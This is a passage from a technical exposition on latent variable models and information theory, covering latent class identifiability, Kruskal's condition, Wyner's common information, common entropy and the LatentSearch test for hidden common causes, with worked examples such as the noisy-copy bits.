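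Most tables violate at least one of these inequalities. *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Latent Class Model through model boundary decomposition* (Allman, Baños Cervantes and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulation that drew a million distributions uniformly from all those on three bits and took 1,000 observations from each. The data lay strictly inside the two-class model in 8.38% of cases. Counting parameters can greatly understate how many distributions are excluded by limiting the number of latent classes. For two three-valued observables and one bit, the three-class model and the table both have 17 degrees of freedom, but the paper estimates that only about 0.019% of distributions fit the model.

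### Kruskal's condition

A theorem of Kruskal's from the 1970s gives a sufficient condition for three observables to determine a latent with k values. For each observable, write its distribution in each class as a row of numbers. The Kruskal rank of this list is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If the three Kruskal ranks satisfy

I1 + I2 + I3 ≥ 2k + 2

and every class has positive probability, the joint distribution determines the class sizes and all the conditional probabilities, up to relabeling.

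For two classes and three bits, the right-hand side is 6. A bit has Kruskal rank 2 if its probability of being 1 differs between the classes, and rank 1 otherwise. The condition therefore holds exactly when all three bits depend on the class. For three classes the right-hand side is 8, but the ranks of three bits sum to at most 6. The ranks of three observables with three values each can sum to 9, and for almost all parameter values they do.

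To handle more than three observables, Allman, Matias and Rhodes sort them into three groups and treat each group as a single observable with many values. For bits, they find that k classes are generically identifiable if

n ≥ 2⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Five bits are enough for four classes, and nine for ten. This condition is sufficient, though perhaps not necessary. But having fewer parameters than degrees of freedom is not a safe substitute. Leo Goodman studied three classes with four bits, where the model has 14 parameters and the table has 15 degrees of freedom. The distributions it can produce have only 13 dimensions, so a continuous family of latents fits each typical one.

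A result that holds "generically" can have exceptions. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023) cites a stronger guarantee that rules them out, which requires 2k − 1 observables and that each observable's distribution also differ sufficiently across the classes. For ten classes, this means 19 observables instead of nine.

All these guarantees compare latents with the same number of values. They do not exclude larger mediators, and the three-bit distribution above has many of those, including a copy of all three bits. They also assume that the exact distribution is available. To see what happens with samples, Allman, Baños Cervantes and their co-authors simulated three bits that each equal a hidden fair bit except for independent errors. They recorded how often the best-fitting two-class model lay in the interior, where the true model lies:

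| Error rate of each bit | 50 observations | 100 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 81% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 38% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 11% | 12% | 35% |

In the remaining cases, the best fit lay on the boundary of the model, typically with one class never giving one of the two answers, although both classes actually gave both. With an error rate of 0.4, this happened in about two-thirds of the samples, even with 1,000 observations each. A latent that is unique in theory may therefore not be recoverable from the data if it only weakly influences the observables.

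### Choosing the number of classes

Kruskal's condition takes k as given. Allman, Matias and Rhodes call the choice of k important but leave it aside, and in CorEx the user also supplies k. The objection is that by choosing the cap, the researcher decides in advance what the method will find.

One reply is to start with one class and add more until the best fit differs from the observed frequencies by no more than sampling error would explain. The usual test of fit needs spare degrees of freedom. With four bits and two classes there are 15 − 9 = 6, but with three bits there are none, so a researcher can reject the model only if the frequencies violate the inequalities.

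Another way to choose k, the number of values the latent can take, is to maximize an information criterion, which is the log-likelihood minus a penalty for each parameter. The penalty should reflect the model's actual number of dimensions. For two bits and two classes, the model has three dimensions, although its formula has five parameters.

Both methods also depend on the sample size. If observables within a class are nearly but not exactly independent, a large enough sample will reveal the remaining dependence, and the test or criterion will select a larger k. Theory can sometimes supply a k that does not depend on the sample size. For example, a gene with two variants gives three possible genotypes in people.

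### Classes that are rarely used

Under a cap on cardinality, a class that contains half the population counts the same as one that contains one person in a thousand. In an extreme example from Braun and colleagues, Y equals X, and X takes n values, each twice as likely as the one before. Every mediator must determine X, so it needs at least n values. But the entropy of X stays below 2 bits however large n is, because a few values account for nearly all the probability.

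Rare classes should sometimes count in full. A doctor looking for a rare disease, for example, would not want a method that discounts a class because few patients belong to it. When the rare values don't matter, the usual remedy is to allow a small error. With n = 10, a latent with five values can reproduce a distribution that omits the five rarest values of X, whose total probability is 3%.

Some tables need many latent values even when an error is allowed. *Latent-Kernel Discrete Flow Maps for Few-Step Generation* (2026) considers d bits distributed uniformly over the patterns with an even number of 1s, for which an exact mediator needs 2^(d−1) values. The paper measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It proves that an approximation with error ε below 1/3 needs more than (1 − 3ε) 2^(d−1)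 values. With ten bits and an error of 0.1, that means at least 359 values, compared with 512 for an exact mediator. Allowing an error can therefore distinguish tables that need many values only for rare cases from tables that need them throughout.

### Real-valued latents

The latent is often a real number, such as an ability score. It then has infinitely many possible values, so researchers usually limit the number of dimensions instead. This limit alone does not exclude a latent that copies every observable, because a single real number can encode them all. The answers to ten yes-or-no questions can be the first ten binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Several real-valued measurements can also be combined into one number by taking the first digit of each, then the second digit of each, and so on.

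A limit on dimension becomes meaningful when the observables may depend on the latent only through a restricted class of functions. In the linear factor model with one factor,

Xi = ai Λ + Ei,

where Λ has variance 1 and the errors Ei are independent of Λ and of one another. No linear function can pick out the digits of a number, which rules out the encoding above. The covariance of Xi and Xj is ai aj, so the model behaves much like two classes with bits. Two normal variables leave a continuous range of solutions that includes both copies, as in the example from Suppes and Zanotti. If three normal variables all have a correlation of 0.64 with one another, each must have a correlation of 0.8 with Λ, up to a common sign, and the copies drop out. With four observables, the model also predicts that

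cov(X1,X2) cov(X3,X4) = cov(X1,X3) cov(X2,X4) = cov(X1,X4) cov(X2,X3),

which data can contradict.

The protection weakens as the class of functions grows. Karakasis and Saad warn about this for methods that transform two recordings until the results correlate strongly. A rich enough class of transformations can produce a high correlation by itself, so anyone who uses a flexible model needs a separate argument that the shared quantity is real.

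Noise can also limit how much information a real-valued latent passes to the observables. Suppose each observable depends on Λ only through its own reading of Λ, which has an independent error of about 0.01. The error blurs everything beyond roughly the seventh binary digit, so information stored in the tenth digit is lost. If the error is normal with variance N and Λ has variance S, a reading carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits about Λ. When S/N is 15, the limit is 2 bits, even though Λ has infinitely many values.

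## Limiting how much information the latent carries: Wyner's common information

Unlike a cap on cardinality, a limit on information takes into account how often the latent takes each value, because a rare value adds little to the average. Wyner's common information is the least information about X and Y that any mediator can carry:

C(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;Λ), over all Λ with I(X;Y|Λ) = 0.

In the earlier example, where Y equals X and each value of X is twice as likely as the one before, C equals H(X). This stays below 2 bits however many values X has, even though a mediator must have at least as many values as X. We also don't need to cap the number of latent values in advance because, as Karakasis and Saad note, some latent with at most |X| × |Y| values always attains the minimum.

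### What the measure counts

A mediator leaves no residual dependence, so for two observables the expansion given earlier reduces to

I(X,Y;Λ) = I(X;Λ) + I(Y;Λ) − I(X;Y).

The data fix I(X;Y), so the best mediator is the one that minimizes the sum of its information about X and its information about Y. A copy of X makes the first term as large as possible, since it contains all the information in X.

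C is never smaller than the mutual information. Someone who knows a mediator learns nothing more about X from Y, so Λ and Y together carry exactly I(X;Λ) bits about X. Together they also carry at least as much as Y alone. Therefore

I(X,Y;Λ) ≥ I(X;Λ) ≥ I(X;Y).

A latent that copies X carries H(X) bits and one that copies Y carries H(Y), so C is at most the smaller of the two entropies.

The gap above mutual information has a meaning of its own. For any mediator,

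I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y) = I(X;Λ|Y) + I(Y;Λ|X),

which is what the latent reveals about each observable beyond what the other one already reveals, a quantity that returns with natural latents. Karakasis and Saad credit M. Kaplan with the condition for C to equal the mutual information. X must consist of a part V and a remainder, Y must consist of the same V and another remainder, and the remainders must be independent given V. If two people watch the same coin toss and each also tosses a private coin, for example, both quantities are 1 bit. For most distributions C is strictly larger.

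The objective counts information about the observables, which can be much less than the latent's own entropy:

I(X,Y;Λ) = H(Λ) − H(Λ|X,Y).

Adding an independent fair coin toss to a mediator raises both terms on the right by one bit and leaves the information unchanged, so randomness unrelated to the data is not penalized. Common entropy, a different measure, minimizes the latent's whole entropy instead and can select a different latent.

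### The noisy copy

For the noisy copy, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and each bit has an entropy of 1, so C lies between these numbers. Wyner found that the best latent is the symmetric one from the discussion of two classes, which sits halfway between the two bits. Flip X with probability

a = (1 − √0.8)/2 ≈ 0.053

to get Λ, then flip Λ with the same probability, independently, to get Y.

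Write h(p) for the entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability p. Since X and Y are independent given a mediator,

I(X,Y;Λ) = H(X,Y) − H(X|Λ) − H(Y|Λ).

For the halfway latent, this is 1.469 − 2h(0.053) = 1.469 − 0.596 = 0.873 bits. Other mediators carry more:

| Latent | I(X;Λ) | I(Y;Λ) | I(X,Y;Λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of both bits | 1 | 1 | 1.469 |
| Copy of X | 1 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Differs from X with probability 0.02 and from Y with probability 0.083 | 0.859 | 0.586 | 0.914 |
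| Differs from each with probability 0.053 | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.873 |

The label of probability 5/9 that served as a Reichenbachian common cause carries 0.948 bits of information. Limiting the latent to two values allows every latent in the table except the copy of both bits, while minimizing information selects only the last latent in the table.

A short argument proves that no mediator does better, whatever its number of values. At each value of Λ, let s be the probability that X is 0 minus the probability that it is 1, and let t be the same difference for Y. Because the bits are independent at that value, they agree with probability (1 + st)/2. Overall they agree with probability 0.9, so the average of st is 0.8. The uncertainty left about X at that value is h((1 − s)/2), which depends only on u = s²:

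g(u) = 1 − (u/2 + u²/12 + u³/30 + …)/ln 2.

Every term in the brackets is increasing and none is concave except the first, which is a straight line, so g is decreasing and concave. Hence

g(s²) + g(t²) ≤ 2g((s² + t²)/2) ≤ 2g(|st|).

The first step uses concavity, and the second holds because (s² + t²)/2 is at least |st|. Concavity also implies that the average of 2g(|st|) over the values of Λ is at most 2g(0.8), which is 2h(0.053). So a mediator leaves at most 0.596 bits of uncertainty about the two bits and carries at least 0.873 bits about them. It reaches this minimum only if s and t are equal, with s² = 0.8, at every value of Λ. The halfway latent is therefore the only mediator that reaches the minimum, apart from relabeling its values or splitting a value into several with the same effect.

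This latent is not a function of the data. When both bits are 0, Λ is 0 with probability 0.997 and 1 otherwise. When the bits disagree, Λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The latent has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.127 bits remain uncertain given X and Y. Requiring the latent to be a function of the data would raise the minimum information it carries to 1 bit. Each value of such a latent corresponds to a set of cells in the 2×2 table, and X and Y can be independent within that set only if it forms a rectangle. The whole table is ruled out because X and Y are dependent within it. The least informative remaining options divide the table into its two rows or its two columns, which makes the latent a copy of X or Y.

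The running example describes Y as a corrupted version of X, and the mediator that fits this description is a copy of X. Minimizing information instead selects the halfway latent for any pair with the same table, regardless of how the pair arose. This choice assumes that the best latent for explaining the dependence is the one that carries the least information about the observables. This assumption is justified in two coding problems for which C is the exact answer.

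### One shared message for two receivers

In the Gray–Wyner network, which Robert Gray and Aaron Wyner introduced in 1974, an encoder takes a long sequence of independent draws of the pair (X, Y). It sends a shared message to two receivers, at R0 bits per draw, and a private message to each, at R1 and R2 bits per draw. The first receiver must recover the X values and the second must recover the Y values, with an error that vanishes as the sequence grows.

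A set of rates works exactly when some latent satisfies

R0 ≥ I(X,Y;Λ), R1 ≥ H(X|Λ) and R2 ≥ H(Y|Λ).

The shared message describes the latent, and each private message supplies what the latent leaves uncertain. With no waste, the three rates add up to

I(X,Y;Λ) + H(X|Λ) + H(Y|Λ) = H(X,Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

No code can use fewer than H(X,Y) bits per draw in total, so residual dependence is the number of bits per draw that the network uses beyond this minimum. The total reaches the minimum exactly when Λ is a mediator. Among the codes that achieve this, the smallest shared rate is C.

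For the noisy copy, all the mediators in the table give a total of 1.469 bits per draw, but they divide it differently:

| What the shared message describes | Shared | Private, X | Private, Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both bits | 1.469 | 0 | 0 | 1.469 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.469 | 1.469 |
| The halfway latent | 0.873 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 1.469 |

The encoder can describe a latent with 1 bit of entropy in 0.873 bits because it doesn't have to transmit a particular random draw of Λ. The encoder and receivers can agree in advance on a list of about 2^(0.873n) binary sequences of length n. The encoder then sends the position of a sequence that differs from each of the X and Y sequences in about 5.3% of places. When n is large, a list of this size almost always contains such a sequence.

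Xu, Liu and Chen (2013), in *Wyner's Common Information*, allowed the receivers some errors and considered the lowest shared rate possible when the total rate is at its minimum for those errors. For the noisy copy, the shared rate stays at 0.873 bits as long as each receiver's permitted error rate is at most 5.3%. Within this range, permitting more errors shortens only the private messages. At 5.3% they disappear, and the shared message alone is the shortest description of the pair that is accurate enough for both receivers. Above 5.3%, the shared rate falls too.

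### Shared randomness for two machines

In Wyner's other problem, two machines that cannot communicate must generate sequences that look like independent draws of (X, Y). Each has unlimited private randomness, and both receive the same random message. That message needs C bits per draw to make the divergence between the output and target distributions, divided by the number of draws, as small as desired.

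For the noisy copy, both machines can receive the same fair bit for each draw. The first outputs it unchanged, and the second flips it with probability 0.1. The latent is then a copy of X, which requires 1 shared bit per draw. If each machine instead privately flips the shared bit with probability 0.053, the outputs still have the right distribution, and the shared bits need not be completely random. The private flips blur the differences between similar shared sequences, so over n draws, choosing from a well-spread list of about 2^(0.873n) sequences has nearly the same effect as choosing from all 2^n.

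The measure ignores some of the latent's randomness because private noise does not count toward the message rate in this problem, so the best method moves as much randomness as possible out of the shared message. Mutual information would underestimate the required rate. It is 0.531 bits for this pair, but no message of that rate can make the two outputs sufficiently dependent.

### More than two observables

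Liu, Xu and Chen (2010), in *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables*, extended the definition to n observables and proved that both coding results still hold, with one receiver or machine for each observable. Writing X for the whole collection again,

C(X1, …, Xn) = min I(X;Λ), over all mediators Λ.

For a mediator Λ, the identity becomes I(X;Λ) = Σ I(Xi;Λ) − TC(X). A copy of all the observables except one is a mediator, so C is at most the joint entropy of any n − 1 of them. If the observables are divided into two groups, a mediator makes the groups conditionally independent, so it must carry at least as much information as the mutual information between them. This gives a lower bound on C, and Xu and colleagues use the division that makes the bound largest.

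For the three-bit parity distribution, these bounds are 1 and 2 bits, and the true value is 2. By the earlier parity argument, every mediator determines all three bits, which together have 2 bits of entropy. A copy of any two bits therefore carries as little information as a mediator can. Limiting information excludes copies only when a less informative mediator exists.

The word "common" can also mislead. Adding an observable never lowers C, even if nothing is common to the whole collection. C is also positive for the parity bits, although every pair of them is independent.

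### Normal variables

Limiting information is especially useful for real-valued latents, because a limit on the number of dimensions does not exclude copies. Specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits, so an exact copy of a continuous observable carries infinite information, and any finite limit on information excludes it.

Let X and Y be jointly normal with correlation ρ > 0. As before, a normal latent whose correlations with X and Y are a and b is a mediator if ab = ρ. It carries

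I(X,Y;Λ) = ½ log₂ [ (1 − ρ²) / ((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ]

bits. Multiplying out the denominator gives 1 + ρ² − a² − b², which is largest when a² + b² is smallest. With the product of a and b fixed, that happens when both equal √ρ. The result is

C(X;Y) = ½ log₂ [ (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) ].

At ρ = 0.9, C is ½ log₂ 19, or about 2.12 bits, compared with a mutual information of 1.20 bits. The latent that attains C has a correlation of 0.949 with each observable and leaves 10% of each one's variance unexplained. Suppes and Zanotti proposed this latent as an alternative to their copy. Increasing a, its correlation with X, raises the information it carries to 2.89 bits at a = 0.99 and 6.14 bits at a = 0.9999, and the information grows without bound as a approaches 1.

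Xu and his co-authors used estimation theory to prove that latents that aren't normal cannot do better. Because Λ mediates between X and Y, the two are independent once Λ is known, so the best guesses of X and Y from Λ must account for all of their covariance. This requires the guesses to have enough variance, which limits the variance that Λ can leave unexplained. For a given amount of unexplained variance, normal variables have the most remaining uncertainty, so a normal latent carries the least information.

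Real measurements have limited precision, so a copy of one carries a finite amount of information. If X has variance 1 and an instrument rounds it to two decimal places, a copy carries about 8.7 bits. For the rounded pair with ρ = 0.9, C is at most 2.12 bits, because any mediator between the original variables also mediates between the rounded ones and carries no more information about them than about the originals. This bound holds however finely the instrument rounds, although finer rounding increases the information in a copy.

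The Gray–Wyner network cannot reconstruct continuous variables exactly at any finite rate. Xu and his colleagues restored the coding interpretation by allowing a small mean squared error. For normal variables with variance 1, the smallest shared rate equals C for every permitted error up to 1 − ρ, when the total rate is as low as that error allows.

### Finding the minimum

C is hard to compute in general, and closed formulas exist for only a few families of distributions. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, explain that the objective is convex but the set of mediators is not. If two rules for assigning Λ to the data both produce mediators, a mixture of the two rules may not produce one.

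In the noisy copy example, let Λ equal X half the time and Y half the time, at random, with no record of which. When Λ is 0, each bit is 0 with probability 0.95. Both are 0 with probability 0.9, whereas independence would require 0.9025. A copy of X or a copy of Y leaves no residual dependence, but this mixture leaves about 0.004 bits. A numerical search that moves in small steps can therefore stop at a latent that is better than nearby latents but worse than a distant mediator, and the usual guarantees of convex optimization do not apply.

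Any mediator the search finds still gives an upper bound on C, and mutual information gives a lower one. Sula and Gastpar (2021) proved another lower bound for continuous variables in *Lower bound on Wyner's Common Information*. It equals the C of the normal pair with the same variances and covariance, minus the KL divergence of the actual distribution from the normal one. The bound is exact when the observables are normal, and also when both are readings of one signal with normal noise, even if the signal itself is not normal. For distributions far from normal, the bound can be negative and therefore useless.

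The best latent is not always unique either. In the earlier example of four points on a circle, X is a random point and Y is either the same point or the next one clockwise. Two different rows of the joint probability table share at most one column with positive probability, and two different columns share at most one such row. Each value of a mediator can therefore cover at most two of the eight possible pairs, which leaves at most 1 bit of uncertainty about which pair occurred. The joint entropy is 3 bits, so C is at least 2 bits. A copy of X or a copy of Y carries exactly 2 bits, so both are optimal. They are different latents because X only narrows Y down to two points.

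There is also a continuous range of optimal latents between the copies. Each contains the value of X with probability q and the value of Y otherwise, along with a label for which variable was copied. Unlike the unlabeled mixture of the noisy bits, this latent is always a mediator, because the label identifies the copy. It carries 2 bits whatever the value of q, so minimizing information can't decide among these latents, and in this case it doesn't exclude the copy of either observable.

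Even when the minimizer is unique, the number C does not identify it. Karakasis and Saad stress that common information measures how much two recordings share but not what they share. A value of 0.873 bits might belong to two noisy sensors or to two medical tests. A distribution whose best latent has many values could also have this C, although the best latent for the noisy copy has only two. Recovering the latent itself requires the minimizing rule P(Λ|X,Y), and interpreting its values also requires evidence from outside the joint distribution.

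### Tolerating some residual dependence

With real data, exact mediation is often too strict. Wyner also considered a version that tolerates a set amount of residual dependence, γ:

Cγ(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;Λ), over all Λ with I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ γ.

At γ = 0 this quantity equals C. It falls as γ rises and reaches zero when γ equals the mutual information, because a latent that carries no information then meets the condition. In the Gray–Wyner network, γ is the number of extra bits per draw allowed in the total so that the shared message can be shorter. *Relaxed Wyner's Common Information* (Gastpar and Sula, 2019) applies this to media delivery, where a server can store what two files have in common near the users and send the rest of a file when a user requests it.

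The 2019 paper on the Gaussian case gives an explicit formula for normal variables. Let α = √(1 − 2^(−2γ)), with γ in bits. As long as α is at most ρ,

Cγ = ½ log₂ [ (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × (1 − α)/(1 + α) ].

The latent that attains it leaves a correlation of α between X and Y. At ρ = 0.9 the values are:

| Residual dependence allowed (bits) | Correlation left | Information needed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
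| 0 | 0 | 2.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 1.20 | 0.9 | 0 |

Allowing 0.01 bits of conditional dependence, rather than none, reduces the information the latent must carry by about 0.17 bits. Two latents can therefore carry noticeably different amounts of information while both look like mediators in a modest sample.

Many methods replace the fixed tolerance with a price. They minimize

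I(X,Y;Λ) + μ I(X;Y|Λ),

where μ is the price of a bit of residual dependence. For normal variables, the solution leaves a correlation of 1/μ if μ is greater than 1/ρ. No finite price therefore produces an exact mediator. A price of 10 leaves a correlation of 0.1, or 0.007 bits. If μ is at most 1/ρ, which is 1.11 when ρ = 0.9, the best solution is a constant latent that explains nothing. The choice of price matters as much here as the choice of k did for latent classes.

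### Learned coders

The same trade-off appears in neural networks that learn to split information into shared and private parts. de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, built an image coder for two vision tasks, such as identifying objects and estimating depth. It produces one shared representation and a private one for each task. Training minimizes the errors on the tasks plus a weighted sum of the rates,

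β R0 + R1 + R2.

For exact reconstruction of X and Y, the formulas for the network turn the weighted sum into

H(X,Y) + I(X;Y|Λ) + (β − 1) I(X,Y;Λ).

At β = 1 the final term disappears and only residual dependence remains, so every mediator is optimal, including a copy of both observables. At β = 2 a constant latent is always optimal, because sending everything privately requires a total rate of H(X) + H(Y), and no latent can lower the weighted sum below that. A weight between 1 and 2 penalizes both residual dependence and the information the latent carries. The formula describes the coder only approximately, because the coder allows errors, but de Andrade and colleagues likewise warn that training for either extreme does not guarantee a meaningful shared channel.

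The experiments broadly follow the theory. On synthetic data with 1.32 bits of mutual information per element, the shared channel used more than the measured mutual information at β = 1 and less at β = 2, with β = 1.5 in between. In another test, the tasks were to identify a handwritten digit and its color. The coder put most of its information in the shared channel when each digit had its own fixed color, and very little there when the color was random. Across the vision experiments, the coder reduced the total transmitted rate by about 82% on average compared with separate coders for each task, at equal performance.

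These savings do not establish that the shared channel contains Wyner's latent. The rates on the synthetic data were well above the theoretical values, and training is a non-convex optimization that isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum. The shared representation is also a deterministic function of the image, but the least informative mediator may need randomness of its own, as the noisy copy shows.

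## Limiting the latent's entropy, and what a small latent says about hidden causes

Wyner's measure ignores any randomness in the latent that is unrelated to the observables. A limit on entropy counts all of it. Kumar, Li and El Gamal (2014), in *Exact Common Information*, define the common entropy of X and Y as the least entropy any mediator can have:

G(X;Y) = min H(Λ), over all Λ with I(X;Y|Λ) = 0.

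A latent's entropy is the information it carries about the data plus H(Λ|X,Y), the uncertainty about the latent that remains once the data are known. G is therefore at least C. It is at most the smaller of H(X) and H(Y), because a copy of either variable is a mediator. G is zero only when X and Y are independent.

### Exact simulation

Common entropy answers a stricter version of Wyner's problem of two machines with a shared random message. Kumar and colleagues ask the machines to produce a single pair (X, Y) with exactly the right distribution, and they allow messages of different lengths. The least average message length R satisfies

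G(X;Y) ≤ R < G(X;Y) + 1,

because a code in which no message is the beginning of another needs at least H(Λ) bits on average to describe Λ, and the best such code needs less than one bit more.

A single latent for several independent pairs can have less entropy than separate latents have in total. Let X and Y be bits that are never both 1, with probability 1/3 for each of the other three combinations. The lowest-entropy latent for one pair has 0.918 bits, so separate latents for two independent pairs have 1.837 bits in total. Kumar and colleagues found a single latent for both pairs with only 1.753 bits. Its four values have probabilities 4/9, 3/9, 1/9 and 1/9. By contrast, Wyner's measure C is exactly twice as large for two independent pairs as for one.

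As the number of pairs grows, the common entropy per pair approaches a limit called the exact common information rate. This rate is at least C, and Kumar and colleagues left open whether they are always equal. *On Exact and ∞-Rényi Common Informations* (2018) found numerically that the rate is higher than C for pairs like the noisy copy, and *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* gives a closed formula for the rate of such pairs. *Exact Common Information and Exact Channel Synthesis for Correlated Discrete Sources* (Yu, 2026) derives a formula for every pair with finitely many values.

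At each value of a mediator, Yu's formula uses the pairing of X's and Y's distributions, dependent or not, that has the largest average of log₂(1/P(x, y)), and subtracts H(X) and H(Y) at that value. The rate is the average of this difference over the mediator's values, minimized over all mediators. For the noisy copy, Wyner's latent achieves the minimum. Given that latent, the two bits disagree 10% of the time when paired independently and 10.6% of the time under the pairing in the formula, which raises the rate from 0.873 to 0.890 bits.

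For continuous observables, a limit on entropy excludes every continuous latent, including the normal latent that attains C for two normal variables, because continuous latents have infinite entropy. Discrete mediators with finite entropy still exist. For a correlation of 0.9, a formula that Yu reports gives an exact rate of 2.81 bits, compared with a C of 2.12 bits.

### The lopsided latent

For a single draw of the noisy copy, entropy selects a different latent from Wyner's. Suppose first that the latent has two values. Let w be the probability of one of them, and let u and v be the probabilities that X = 1 and Y = 1 given that value. The two bits have a covariance of 0.2. Since they are independent at each value of the latent, all of this covariance comes from differences between the two values, which gives

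(u − ½)(v − ½) = 0.2 × (1 − w)/w.

The left side is at most 1/4, so (1 − w)/w is at most 5/4 and w is at least 4/9. The same argument applies to the other value, so the most uneven split possible is 4/9 to 5/9. The minimum entropy of a two-valued mediator is therefore h(4/9) = 0.991 bits.

Reaching this minimum requires u and v to be both 0 or both 1. When both are 0, one value of the latent, which has probability 4/9, forces X = Y = 0, and at the other value each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.9. This latent is the random label that served earlier as a Reichenbachian common cause, and it carries 0.948 bits of information.

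Kumar and colleagues proved that when both observables are bits, a latent needs at most three values to reach the minimum entropy. If two latent values leave the same set of values possible for Y, moving their distributions for Y slightly further apart and adjusting their probabilities can lower the entropy. At the minimum, each latent value must therefore leave a different set possible, and a bit has only three nonempty sets of possible values.

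The same argument applies to X, which leaves only a few cases to check. For the noisy copy, the only three-valued candidates for the minimum have one value that forces both bits to be 0, one that forces both to be 1, and one that leaves both undetermined. When the two forcing values are equally likely, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.52 bits. Entropy is lowest at the ends of this family, where one of the forcing values has probability zero and the latent is the lopsided one. The minimum is therefore 0.991 bits however many values the latent can take.

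| Latent | Entropy | Information about X and Y | Left uncertain by X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided latent | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.043 |
| Wyner's halfway latent | 1 | 0.873 | 0.127 |
| Copy of X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy of both bits | 1.469 | 1.469 | 0 |

Wyner's latent has no lower entropy than a copy of X. The lopsided latent's entropy is lower than both by only 0.009 bits, and it has an equally good mirror image in which one value forces both bits to 1. When the bits differ, the first version groups the case with (1, 1) and the mirror image groups it with (0, 0). Swapping 0 and 1 leaves the table unchanged, so the data give no reason to prefer either version.

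The noise determines how much less entropy the latent can have than a copy. If Y differs from X with probability 0.01, common entropy is above 0.9999 bits, almost the same as for a copy. If the probability is 0.4, common entropy is only 0.650 bits.

In other cases, the latent with the least entropy is a copy of an observable. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be an erasure mark with probability p and equal X otherwise. Kumar and colleagues show that the common entropy is the smaller of 1 and h(p) + 1 − p, which are the entropies of X and Y. At p = 0.9 these are 1 and 0.569 bits, so the lowest-entropy latent is a copy of Y. This copy has three values, while a copy of X has only two, so limiting cardinality would select X instead.

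### Latents computed from the data

The lopsided latent requires a random choice when both bits are 0. Many researchers instead want a latent they can compute from the observables, which means H(Λ|X,Y) = 0. The latent's entropy then equals its mutual information with the observables, so Wyner's measure and common entropy agree.

For the noisy copy, the earlier argument about rectangles of cells shows that the best such latent is a copy of X or of Y, with 1 bit of entropy. Banning randomness raises the minimum entropy by only 0.009 bits, but it excludes every mediator that is not a copy or a more detailed version of one.

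The restriction does not always have this effect. In the earlier example, two people watch the same coin toss and each toss a private coin. The shared toss is both a mediator and a function of the data. It has 1 bit of entropy, while a copy of everything one person saw has 2.

### A price on entropy

As with Wyner's measure, finding the minimum is hard in general, and here the quantity to be minimized is not even convex. Kocaoglu and colleagues instead set a price β on each bit of entropy and minimize the loss

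I(X;Y|Λ) + β H(Λ).

Extreme prices bring back trivial latents. For any latent,

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y,Λ) = I(X;Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ).

A constant latent has a loss of I(X;Y). When β is 1 or more, the inequality shows that no latent has a lower loss, so a latent that explains nothing is always optimal. A copy of X has a loss of βH(X), which approaches zero as β does. At β = 0.01, copying a noisy bit gives a loss of 0.01 bits, and the lopsided latent's loss is lower by less than 0.0001 bits.

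The constant latent is also a local minimum for every positive weight β on entropy. Adding a new value with a tiny probability ε raises the entropy penalty by at least βε log₂(1/ε) but reduces the dependence by at most a fixed multiple of ε. A search that starts near a constant latent can therefore stay there even if a much better latent exists.

Kocaoglu and colleagues' algorithm, LatentSearch, starts with a random rule q(λ|x, y) for assigning one of k latent values to each pair. It combines the rule with P(x, y) to compute q(λ|x), q(λ|y) and q(λ), which are the latent's probabilities given X alone, given Y alone, and overall. It then replaces the rule with

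q(λ|x) q(λ|y) / q(λ)^(1−β),

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1 for each pair, and repeats both steps.

For an exact mediator, Bayes' rule makes P(λ|x, y) proportional to P(λ|x) P(λ|y) / P(λ), which is the update at β = 0. A positive β multiplies this by q(λ)^β, which favors latent values that are already common and so tends to reduce the latent's entropy.

For the noisy copy, suppose the search starts with a latent Λ that differs from X a quarter of the time. One update raises the probability that Λ = 1 from 0.75 to 0.875 when both bits are 1, and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.563 when X = 1 and Y = 0. Residual dependence falls from 0.412 to 0.223 bits. After about six updates, the latent is almost exactly a mediator. It differs from X with probability 0.051 and from Y with probability 0.054, so it is close to Wyner's latent.

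The entropy penalty has no effect in this run. The starting rule treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, so both latent values keep a probability of ½ and the factor q(λ)^β cancels. Even at β = 1, the search ends at a latent with a loss of 1 bit, although a constant latent has a loss of only 0.531 bits.

Kocaoglu and colleagues proved that LatentSearch stops changing only at stationary points of the loss, which need not be minima. They also proved that at β = 1 it converges to a local minimum or a saddle point. However, a constant latent is already optimal at that value, so the guarantee does not cover the values of β at which the search is useful. In practice, for variables with five values, LatentSearch settled after about 200 updates, while gradient descent took 350,000 steps and reached worse solutions.

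### A test for hidden causes

In 2018, Kocaoglu and colleagues used small latents to decide whether a hidden common cause accounts for all the dependence between X and Y or X also influences Y directly. They assumed real hidden causes have low entropy, and conjectured that when a direct influence exists, nearly every distribution needs a mediator whose entropy is not much below that of X or Y.

The test runs LatentSearch with many weights on the latent's entropy and from many starting points. Among the latents that leave residual dependence below a small tolerance, it picks the one with the least entropy. If that entropy is at or below a threshold, the test attributes the dependence to the hidden cause alone; otherwise, it infers a direct influence.

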